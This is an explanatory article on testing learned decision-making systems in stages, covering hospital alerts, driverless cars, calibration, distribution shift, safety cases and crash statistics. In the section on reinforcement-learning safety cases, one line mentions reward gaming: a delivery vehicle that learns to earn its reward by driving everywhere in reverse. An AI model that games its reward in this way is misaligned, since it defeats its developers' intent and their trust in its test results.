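# Testing learned decision-making systems in stages, from benchmark to real-world use

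## What staged testing is, and the ideas it rests on

Staged testing means bringing a learned decision-making system into ordinary use in steps. Each step lets testers see something they could not see before and limits the harm a mistake can do. A learned decision-making system makes choices using a model trained on data or by trial and error. Examples include the software that steers a driverless car, an alarm that identifies the sickest patients on a ward, a robot's controller, and a language model that handles customer requests by operating other software. The system's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions in different situations. Developers nearly always begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method. A system can do well on a benchmark and still fail once people depend on it, and the later stages are meant to catch such failures early.

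### One system, from archive to ward

CHARTwatch is an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Every hour it reads the age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs of patients on the general internal medicine ward, which has 78 beds and admits about 4,000 people a year. It sorts them into high, medium and low risk of deterioration, meaning death in hospital or a move to intensive care, and messages the doctors' phones when a patient is at high risk. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system came into use on the ward.

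The team started with the benchmark stage, using records of admissions from April 2011 to December 2019. They split the records by date to imitate training a model on past patients and using it on future ones. Clinicians wanted few false alarms, so the team set the alert threshold so that 40% of alerted patients would have a bad outcome. A benchmark shows whether the model has learned anything that holds beyond its training cases. This stage poses no risk to patients, but people may trust the benchmark result too readily.

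Replay and simulation come next. In replay, testers feed the system old records as they would have arrived at the time. The Toronto team did this in effect when they cut each stay into six-hour windows and left out any data the hospital had entered after the moment of prediction, though they did not simulate the ward. Replay exposes mistakes about what the system would have known and when. Simulation shows the consequences of the system's own choices, including in situations too dangerous to stage. Waymo (2022), Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, used computer simulation and closed courses before it took its fifth-generation system onto the streets of San Francisco. Simulation adds the risk that testers will trust a simulator whose pedestrians are easier for the system to handle than real ones.

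In November 2019 CHARTwatch began running in shadow mode, which medicine calls a silent trial. It used live patients' data from real databases, but the people giving care did not see its output. The team had planned four months of this, and the pandemic added six more. Shadow mode let the team observe the live data feed, and they found that database connections were unstable, so they dropped medications and nurses' notes from the inputs. The laboratory also switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, so the team had to rescale the values. Shadow mode adds little risk, mostly from connecting new software to working hospital systems. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that shadow runs also exposed faults in embodied agents that isolated tests had missed.

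In supervised live operation, the system acts and a person can stop or override it. Waymo drove more than 2.7 million miles in San Francisco in 2021 with specialists behind the wheel who could take over. CHARTwatch only advises, so a doctor decides whether to act on each alert. This stage shows how people and surroundings respond to the system, but a supervisor who reacts slowly or trusts the system too much can now let it cause real harm. The surroundings can determine whether a system works. The review *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on archived images but failed in Thailand, where poor lighting and weak internet connections made it reject images or time out.

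A limited release gives the system to a small number of ordinary users. In August 2020 two of the ward's seven medical teams began to receive alerts. The other five teams, the nurses and the palliative care service followed, and the whole system was running by October 20. Waymo also widens access in steps. For downtown Phoenix, Waymo (2022) planned to start with employees, with a specialist at the wheel, and then admit selected members of the public. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars in Denver had been carrying only employees for more than a month. At this stage testers learn how the system performs in everyday work, and some of its errors affect people who never signed up for a test.

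Full release with monitoring reveals rare events and slow changes, but it also lets any remaining fault repeat everywhere at once. The surprises on the Toronto ward were mild. For example, a handful of patients were setting off a great many alerts, so in March 2022 the team began to silence alerts after a patient's fifth. A more serious fault appeared at Waymo, whose cars had passed 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). That October, federal investigators opened an inquiry into cars driving past stopped school buses, and a software recall followed. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator opened a further inquiry in 2026 because most of the violations came after the date on which Waymo had reported the fix complete.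 Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Researchers could test whether CHARTwatch helps patients only after its release. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% reduction in that risk. According to the scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the underlying study compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions, from before and after the launch, with 8,470 admissions to units without the alerts. The study did not assign patients at random, so some other change on the ward could account for part of the difference.

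Between two stages, testers should set a stage gate, a condition written down in advance that the system must meet before they go on. CHARTwatch had a target of 40% correct alerts and reached about 31% in the silent run. The launch went ahead, and Pou-Prom and colleagues name no figure that would have prevented it. Launching may well have been the right decision, since a doctor checks every alert, but without a gate an outsider cannot tell whether the testers made a considered exception or let the target slip.

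### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The largest jump in this sequence is from open-loop to closed-loop testing. In open-loop testing, testers score the system's choices without carrying them out. Benchmarks, replay and shadow mode work this way. In closed-loop testing, the system's choices take effect and affect what it encounters next, as in a simulator or on a road.

In an open-loop test of a driving policy, the policy proposes a steering angle for each frame of a recorded drive, and the tester compares it with what the human driver did. If the policy steers slightly too far left every time, the test records only a series of small errors, because each new frame still comes from the human's drive, with the car in the middle of its lane. When the policy controls the car, the same errors move it further left with each frame, until it reaches a position that no driver in the training data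 was ever in. A policy with a low open-loop error can therefore still drive into a ditch. The score can also be too harsh, since a policy that brakes earlier than the human did is penalised for what may have been the better choice.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on running agents that write software, points out that a log from an old system leaves out the requests users never made because that system was slow, and the hard jobs that operators sent elsewhere. Replaying the log can therefore be easier than the real work.

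A simulator can show how a system's actions affect what happens next, but only in the parts of the environment it simulates. At the digital bank Nubank, engineers screen customer-service agents against simulated customers, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes batches of 100 runs that finish in under ten minutes. The engineers replaced every tool that would change something with one that returns a synthetic answer. The tests caught failed tool calls but did not cover delays, side effects or the behaviour of the bank's back-end systems.

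From the first live alert on the Toronto ward, the model's predictions could affect the outcomes used to evaluate it. An alert brings a doctor, who may prevent the patient's move to intensive care. The record then shows a high-risk patient who did fine, so the statistics count a correct alarm as a false one. Pou-Prom and colleagues add that retraining on such records could make the model worse, because the treatment has hidden the danger the model was meant to learn.

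### Calibration

Many systems attach a confidence to their outputs, and people use it to decide when to trust the system and when to handle the case themselves. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence turn out to be true. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, gives an example from driving. If a component assigns a probability of 0.99 to a pedestrian heading for one of several places, the pedestrian must be heading for one of them 99% of the time.

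The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of predictions in group g and N is the total. Suppose a system makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The first group has a gap of 0.20 and the second has none. Each group holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

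The ECE does not show which predictions are miscalibrated. In the example, all of the error comes from the confident predictions, which people are least likely to check. The ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped. If 80 of the predictions at 90% had been right, and 70 of those at 60%, the ECE would again be 0.10. But if all 200 were put into one group, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero.

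A well-calibrated system can also be useless. If 5 in 100 patients on a ward deteriorate, a program that gives every patient a 5% risk has an ECE of zero, but no nurse could use it to decide whom to visit first. It lacks discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing and the constant 5% both give an AUC of 0.5. CHARTwatch had an AUC of 0.79 in the silent run and 0.76 in live use. A high AUC doesn't guarantee good calibration, because halving every risk score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

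Calibration always refers to one population and one definition of the outcome. CHARTwatch's target is that 40% of the patients it marks as high risk will have a bad outcome, which works like a calibration claim for a single group. Pou-Prom and colleagues counted outcomes in two ways. The narrow definition covers death and transfer to intensive care, and the broad one adds transfer to palliative care or to the ward's four-bed unit for sicker patients.

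| Share of alerted stays with the outcome | Target | Silent run, January–May 2020 | Live use, August 2020–March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | 0.40 | 0.306 | 0.272 |
| Death or intensive care only | none | 0.172 | 0.257 |

In the silent run, the same alerts for the same patients were right 31% or 17% of the time, depending on what counted as right. The patient population matters as much as that definition. The team had tuned the 40% figure on older admissions, excluding very short and very long stays, while the silent-run data included those stays and extended into the first wave of COVID-19. The published figures do not separate the effects of these differences. The National Academies' committee made the general point that engineers can calibrate a component only for the conditions in which they assume it will work.

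### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system encounters in use and those its makers built or tested it on. There are three kinds, and each reduces confidence in a different way.

The inputs to a system can change while the correct response to each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a camera system that learned to read road signs in summer may later have to read signs half covered in snow. A snow-covered stop sign still means stop, but the system's training data included few like it.

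Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs. Suppose a symptom checker flags 90% of people who have flu and 10% of people who do not. In a winter week when 200 of every 1,000 users have flu, it flags 180 of them and 80 of the others, so a flagged user has flu 69% of the time. In summer, when only 20 of every 1,000 users have flu, it flags 18 of them and 98 of the others, so a flagged user has flu about 16% of the time. The symptoms of flu and the checker are the same as in winter, but a confidence of 69% is now far too high.

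The relation between input and outcome can also change, which engineers usually call concept drift. A text message about a missed parcel was once nearly always genuine, but after fraudsters copied the wording, the same message was more often fraudulent. The new troponin test in Toronto is another example, because after the switch the same reading meant something different about the patient's heart.

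Real changes tend to combine the three kinds of shift. The pandemic changed which patients were on the ward at St. Michael's, probably how often they deteriorated, and which teams looked after them. The National Academies' committee sorts shifts by cause. Its causes are training data that missed part of the operating conditions (the places, users and circumstances for which the makers claim the system works), training data from a simulator, and rare cases that become common, as when a model from a university hospital moves to one that treats military veterans. Sorting by cause helps in deciding what data to collect, but the three kinds are more useful for correcting a confidence figure, because a known change in how often an outcome occurs needs only arithmetic, while a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes needs new labelled cases.

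### Noise in the world and lack of data

Two systems can both report a probability of 50% for different reasons. Someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times gives heads 50%, and so does someone looking at a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. The first person's uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the tosses themselves, so more tosses will not reduce it. The second person's uncertainty is called epistemic, and a hundred tosses would reduce it a great deal because it comes from a lack of data.

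The committee's report describes a rough way to tell whether uncertainty comes from too little data or from noise. Engineers can plot accuracy against the amount of training data, and if the curve is still rising, more data will help. A better sensor or more careful labels can reduce noise, but some will remain. For example, a car's camera cannot see round a corner. The system then has to allow for the uncertainty, for instance by slowing down and moving closer until it can identify the object ahead. It can also abstain, which means handing the case to a person.

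Staged testing mostly reduces the uncertainty that comes from missing data, because each stage adds cases that the earlier ones lacked. A model's confidence figure does not show whether its uncertainty comes from missing data or from another source, and the figure can be 95% even when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

### Where the approach came from

Testing in stages is older than machine learning. A new drug goes first to a small group, mainly to check that it is safe, then to larger groups, then into a randomised comparison with existing treatment, and regulators keep monitoring it after approval. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* applies this approach to software that would choose heart-rhythm drugs, adding a silent run between the tests on records and the first use by clinicians. In aviation, engineers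 test parts and whole aircraft on the ground, and test pilots fly the aircraft before it carries passengers. Aviation also set a demanding standard for safety. According to a figure quoted by the National Academies, at the 2022 accident rate a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

Software companies added the canary release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first and engineers roll it back if something breaks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) cautions that research on this practice concerns ordinary software, and that few have studied how it transfers to models whose surroundings are changing. In that setting, conditions change while the old and new versions are being compared, and the new version may have learned from the same corrupted data that prompted the update. For language-model agents, *MetaRoute-Bench*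 (2026) proposes much the same order of testing as in medicine: replay, shadow mode, low-risk tasks under hard limits, then a randomised comparison, with the acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. This proposal has much less evidence behind it than the staged testing done by hospitals and car companies.

The National Academies' report is mainly about how poorly learned components fit older engineering practice. It covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, and reflects what was known at the end of 2024. Safety engineers have long used the V-model. On one side of the V, they write requirements and break them into specifications for each part. On the other, they test each part, and then the whole, against those requirements and specifications. A learned component has training examples in place of such a specification, and these never cover every possible input, so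 engineers have no complete list of requirements to test against.

The National Academies' committee compares the best image classifier it cites, which is right 97.0 percent of the time on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher. The comparison is loose, because one figure counts misread pictures and the other counts failures of a safety-critical system, and a car that misreads one picture can still use many others. The committee does not expect better models alone to close the gap, and looks to the system around the model for extra sensors, fault detection, and components that can signal when their outputs are uncertain.

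Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers also have different habits. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, adds that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate to reach a given level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers want one model that works everywhere.

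Engineers can measure how well a system recognises unfamiliar inputs by holding back some examples and showing them to it later. The measurement is valid only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet in use. The committee concluded that nobody can check this before deployment, which is the report's most important finding for people who plan tests.

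## Stating the claim and working out how much evidence it needs

The Toronto team had a target for CHARTwatch's alerts but named no result that would have stopped the launch. Testers can avoid this by writing down, before they collect any results, a claim that the results could contradict. "The car drives safely" is too vague for any test to contradict. A company could instead claim that on mapped city streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, in daylight and dry weather, the current software has at most 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, the average for human drivers. It would also commit to showing this with 95% confidence before it removes the safety driver. Kalra and Paddock used this human average, based on 2013 figures, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research institute RAND.

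| Part of the claim | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Mapped streets up to 35 mph, daylight, dry | The company tests on easy roads and releases the car on hard ones |
| Harmful event | A reported crash | Testers decide afterwards which bumps count |
| Comparator | The average human driver | Nobody can tell whether the rate is good |
| Tolerated rate | 1.9 per million miles | "Few crashes" can mean any number |
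| Confidence level | 95% | A short, lucky run passes |
| Stage gate | The safety driver stays until the company has shown the claim | A failed test changes nothing |

Choosing the comparator takes the most care. A national average includes motorways, drunk drivers and motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock note that motorcycle deaths per mile are about 20 times the overall rate, so excluding motorcycles lowers the human death rate and makes it harder for a driverless car to match. For a driverless city taxi, a better comparator would be human drivers on the same streets at the same hours, if their death rate is known.

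### Safety cases and AMLAS-RL

Counting crashes can settle only part of such a claim, and developers put the rest of the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They divide the main claim into narrower claims that together should imply it, for example that the car detects a pedestrian in time to stop, and that it pulls over when a sensor fails. They support each one with tests, analysis or records. A reviewer can then question a particular piece of evidence, or ask whether the narrower claims leave something out, such as a person lying in the road.

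AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and integrating it into the whole system. It was designed for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it, under the name AMLAS-RL, to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal.

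The biggest changes concern requirements and data. An engineer often can't label a single left turn safe or unsafe, the way they would label a photograph "pedestrian", because its safety depends on what follows. AMLAS-RL therefore sets requirements for whole sequences of behaviour. There is also no fixed dataset to split into training and test portions, so the developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. If training happens in a simulator, the team has to justify the simulator as it would a dataset, by showing it reproduces the real dynamics and covers the operating conditions. A high reward doesn't count as evidence of safety, because a system can earn it in ways nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse.

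The verification team worked through the method with a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. They also ran trials in which the vehicle started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
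| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random trials but failed two of its three requirements near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the planning stage. The failures are a good argument for having a separate team look for difficult starting positions. However, chance alone can move a success rate near 60% by about 3 points either way in 1,000 trials and about 6 points in 250, so neither the 60.2% measured in 1,000 trials nor the 57.6% measured in 250 establishes whether the true rate is at least 60%. The vehicle was also required not to stay in an unsafe zone for more than 20 steps, but the teams compared that limit with an average. An average of 15.9 is possible even if many missions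 went well over 20. The requirements gave no confidence level, and including one would have made the teams address these questions before the trials.

### The rule of three

For rare harms, the usual question is what a clean record proves. Suppose a system completes n trials without a harmful event, and each trial has the same unknown probability p of producing one. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

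(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure is 1%. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

Rearranging the rule gives the amount of testing a claim needs, n ≈ 3 / p. To show at most 1.9 crashes per million miles, the company in the example must drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash. If one crash occurs, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the requirement rises to 2.5 million miles. The confidence level matters as much. With no crashes, the requirement is 2.4 million miles at 99% confidence but only 365,000 at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock report the car industry sometimes uses for components.

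The derivation assumes that p stays the same and that the trials are independent. A software update can change p, so miles driven on the old version count for the new one only if testers can argue that the change was harmless. They also learn little about other junctions from a thousand passes through one. Testers must fix n in advance, because a team that keeps checking the results and stops when they look good no longer has 95% confidence. The same arithmetic can help testers decide how long to run a system in shadow mode.

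### California's test miles

California makes test miles a condition of its autonomous vehicle permits. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 28, 2026), a company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies for commercial deployment. In each testing phase, it must complete 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones, and it must also prepare a safety case. The law firm Sidley adds in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles per phase and that no other state requires a specific number.

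The rule of three shows how little these distances can establish by themselves, even if the vehicle never crashes:

| Crash-free miles | 95% upper bound on the crash rate | Multiple of the average human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 per 3,300 miles | 158 |
| 50,000 | 1 per 16,700 miles | 32 |
| 500,000 | 1 per 167,000 miles | 3.2 |
| 1.6 million | 1 per 526,000 miles | 1 |

A car that crashed ten times as often as the average human driver would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. In the first phase, a crash-free record is even weaker evidence of the car's own safety, because the safety driver prevents some crashes. The regulator also describes the minimum as a number of miles driven, with no maximum number of crashes.

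The regulator did not derive the numbers from a tolerated crash rate either. According to California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the 50,000 miles come from the testing records of companies that had received driverless permits. The department set the lower figure for low-speed vehicles because their routes are more limited. For trucks, it considered how far fleets had driven in tests elsewhere, and their longer routes and higher speeds. It concluded from experience that a company with this much testing knows enough to apply. That is a reasonable basis for an entry requirement, but the records of successful applicants can't show that a company with 20,000 miles would have been more dangerous, or that one with 50,000 was safe.

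The department was stricter about where the miles are driven. Light vehicles must drive all of them on public roads in California, throughout the conditions in which the company intends to operate, because the department considers places such as San Francisco unusually complex. Trucks can count up to 400,000 miles from outside the state, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, a trade-press report. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the outside roads must be the same or comparable in features such as road type, speed, climate and signs. Clear-weather miles across Texas would therefore be weak evidence that a truck can handle a snowy mountain pass in California.

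### How far a car must drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers

Deaths are much rarer than crashes. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. That is 5,500 times California's minimum mileage for a light vehicle in one phase. The US rate changes over time (it was 1.73 in 1994), but this hardly affects the conclusion. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would still need 250 million miles.

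Perfect records are unlikely over such distances, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars must drive if some deaths occur. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers need about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, testers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that the cars are safer, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the cars were only 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock note that showing the cars are at most slightly worse than people might take fewer miles.

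Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets have since grown larger than that, and Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles by July 2025. A large operator can now collect this kind of evidence, but it does so after release and over many versions of its software. Even 100 million miles without a death would leave an upper bound on the death rate of 3 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the 2013 human rate. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that no company can prove its death rate by test driving before release, still holds.

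### Twenty trials of a robot

Robot trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time, so samples are often small. Suppose a robot succeeds at putting away the dishes in 18 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 90%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A robot with a true rate at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of 18 or more successes, and one at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of 18 or fewer. A robot that succeeds 75% of the time would score at least 18 out of 20 in about one test in eleven.

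With 180 successes in 200 trials, the interval narrows to about 85% to 94%. Ten times as many trials make it roughly a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Comparisons between two robots are even less certain. If one robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and a rival in 14, the gap could be due to chance, since two robots that both succeed 80% of the time would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison in six.

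The interval also assumes independent trials, and robot trials often aren't. If the same person sets out the same six plates under the same lamp, the team may learn little more about other kitchens from 20 trials than from five. Tests of language-model agents can be much larger, but the same limits apply. Engineers at Nubank use batches of 100 simulated conversations. A batch of that size with no failures gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and the bound applies only to customers like the simulated ones.

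### What can reduce the burden

Testers can count a more frequent event in place of the one they most want to prevent. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its rate is no higher. Showing the same for deaths takes 275 million miles without one. But injuries are evidence about deaths only if machines have roughly the same ratio of minor to fatal accidents as people, and they may not. A car could avoid nearly every parking scrape and still fail to recognise a lorry lying on its side. Kalra and Paddock cite an early analysis of Google's cars, which had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million test miles. It suggested that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage than human drivers do, but it could not support a conclusion about injuries or deaths.

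The stand-in measure must also be plausibly connected to harm. California's regulator has stopped collecting data on disengagements, when someone switches off the automated driving, because many were routine or precautionary. It now asks companies to report system failures that force a test driver to take over, among other measures. That should be a better measure, although it depends on companies classifying their own failures consistently.

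Prior evidence can also help. A company that has spent years on design reviews and closed-course tests does not begin in ignorance, and the rule of three ignores all of that work. Bayesian inference combines earlier knowledge with new results, but it normally needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can supply with much justification. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others developed, needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most ε", where ε is some very low rate. The method then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits the statement. If θ is the prior confidence, and the aim is to show that the rate is at most p*, the confidence after n clean miles is at least

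θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n]

In this worst case, the favourable probability θ all sits at ε, the highest rate the statement allows, and the rest sits just above p*, where an unacceptable car has the best chance of a clean record. Let p* be the 2013 human death rate and ε a tenth of it. The miles needed for 95% confidence are then:

| Prior confidence that the car is ten times safer than people | Miles without a death |
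|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues by asking what driving adds to earlier confidence. Strong prior confidence cuts the requirement by almost three-quarters from Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while weak confidence raises it. Fifty thousand clean miles would move a prior confidence of 90% to 90.004%. The researcher considers this approach more realistic, but says that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the starting point. In practice, people then argue about where the 90% came from, and a company's own engineers may be too generous.

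Weighting events by severity lets testers combine minor and serious accidents in one score. Suppose they count a reported crash as 1 point, an injury as 10 and a death as 1,000. At the human rates above, 100 million miles would produce 2,050 points, 1,090 of them from about one death. A fleet that drove a million miles at the human death rate would have a 99% chance of having no deaths, so its score would usually leave out more than half of the expected harm. Weighting also assumes that people agree on the weights. It helps stop a company from offsetting one serious injury against a few avoided scrapes, but it can't provide information about deaths that the fleet hasn't driven far enough to observe. Simulation can produce many more dangerous situations, if the simulator models them accurately.

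### Are mileage minimums arbitrary?

Industry's most concrete objection is to the rules on repeat testing. In a letter on a revised version of California's rules, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) complained that seemingly arbitrary changes would trigger another 250,000 test miles. Its examples included new operating hours, a few extra local roads and a different make or model of vehicle. The objection is stronger for the extra roads, since a few similar streets probably add little risk. Night driving, however, changes what the cameras see, and a different vehicle may brake differently or carry its sensors in other positions. A better rule would tie the amount of retesting to how much the change could weaken the existing evidence.

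Sidley raises the broader problem that California has kept its minimums despite research showing that proving safety would take hundreds of millions of miles. The regulator replies that it will not rely solely on the minimum and will judge each application as a whole. The minimum does help catch frequent faults. A fault that causes a crash every 5,000 miles would almost certainly appear within 50,000 miles, and one that causes a crash every 16,700 miles would appear 95% of the time. But a fault that causes a crash every 100,000 miles would appear only 39% of the time, and one that causes a death every 10 million miles would almost never appear.

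The criticism that the 50,000-mile minimum is arbitrary is partly right. The regulator gives no reason to choose 50,000 miles over 40,000 or 70,000, and a minimum tied to a stated fault rate would be easier to defend. But any fixed entry requirement is somewhat arbitrary, and without one a company could apply with almost no experience on public roads. The minimum does harm mainly if companies or the public treat it as proof of safety.

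The reply therefore depends on how well the regulator examines the safety case. The final rules ask for a description covering equipment faults, hazards that arise when everything works as designed, risks specific to AI, cybersecurity and day-to-day operation. The department prescribes no single standard because it recognises none that covers the whole field. After industry comments, it dropped the idea of collecting all the supporting evidence and instead asks companies to explain how their evidence supports the case. It can bring in outside experts and, after an incident on public roads, request more information. For the rare, serious harms that 50,000 miles of driving cannot reveal, a permit will depend largely on whether these reviewers ask to see the evidence behind the description.

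## Why confidence that is accurate on a benchmark becomes wrong in use

A safety case often relies on the system's own confidence. A clinic might argue that a message-sorting tool is safe because a nurse reads every message the tool sorts with less than 90% confidence. The argument holds only if 90% confidence means 90% accuracy on the messages patients actually send. Developers usually check this on benchmark cases and adjust the confidence where it doesn't match the accuracy. They can do both well and still release a system whose confidence is badly wrong, because the adjustment is only reliable for cases that resemble the ones they used.

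### Temperature scaling

The simplest widely used adjustment is temperature scaling. A neural network that chooses between classes gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, before the conversion:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the raw score for class k and p_k is its probability. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence in its top class, and one below 1 raises it. With two classes and raw scores of 2.2 and 0, the network is 90% confident in the first class. At T = 2 that figure drops to 75%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 99%. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

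To choose T, developers hold back some labelled cases during training and find the value that gives the correct answers the highest overall probability. A few hundred cases can be enough, and the network needs no retraining. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) recount in *Beyond Overconfidence* that interest in such corrections grew after Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident.

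A single temperature cannot correct every error in confidence. In the earlier ECE example, the system was right on 70% of the predictions it made with 90% confidence and on 60% of those it made with 60% confidence. If the system chooses between two classes, a temperature of 2.6 corrects the first group's confidence by lowering it to 70%, but it also lowers the second group's confidence, which was already correct, from 60% to 54%.

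The more serious limit is that the temperature T stays the same after fitting. The confidence for a new image depends only on T and the image's raw scores. Suppose a camera system is 85% confident on clear images and right 85% of the time, so T = 1 is correct. If fog halves its accuracy but leaves the raw scores almost as far apart as before, the system needs a much higher T. The developers could not have found that value from their held-back images, which contained no fog.

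### What happened to corrected confidence in image studies

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that temperature scaling works well on data like the data it was fitted to but often fails under even a moderate shift, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 and 2026 studies test newer models and a wider range of shifts.

Lehmann and colleagues attached a simple classifier to each of 16 image models and tested them on four collections of satellite and aerial images. Eight models had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven had been trained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The team fitted T on 400 clean images per collection and never refitted it. They then added artificial cloud and shadow at five levels of severity, covering between about a fifth of the pixels and all of them.

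| Average ECE | Clean images, no correction | Cloud at level 3, no correction | Cloud at level 3, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Models trained on ordinary photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

An ECE of 0.40 means that confidence and accuracy differed by 40 percentage points on average, and almost every model was overconfident. Average accuracy across all 16 models had fallen from 84% to 34%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, since a cloud can cover what the model has to recognise, but a well-calibrated model would have become less confident as its accuracy fell.

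The averages combine gains and losses. At cloud level 3, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one satellite model, Prithvi, by 0.066 but left it above 0.5. It increased the ECE of Swin-Tiny, the best-calibrated model at that level, by 0.069. Choosing a model by its calibration on clean images would not have helped either, because the ranking on clean images had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking under cloud (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The clouds were artificial, and the team retrained only the final classifier, so fully retrained models might behave differently.

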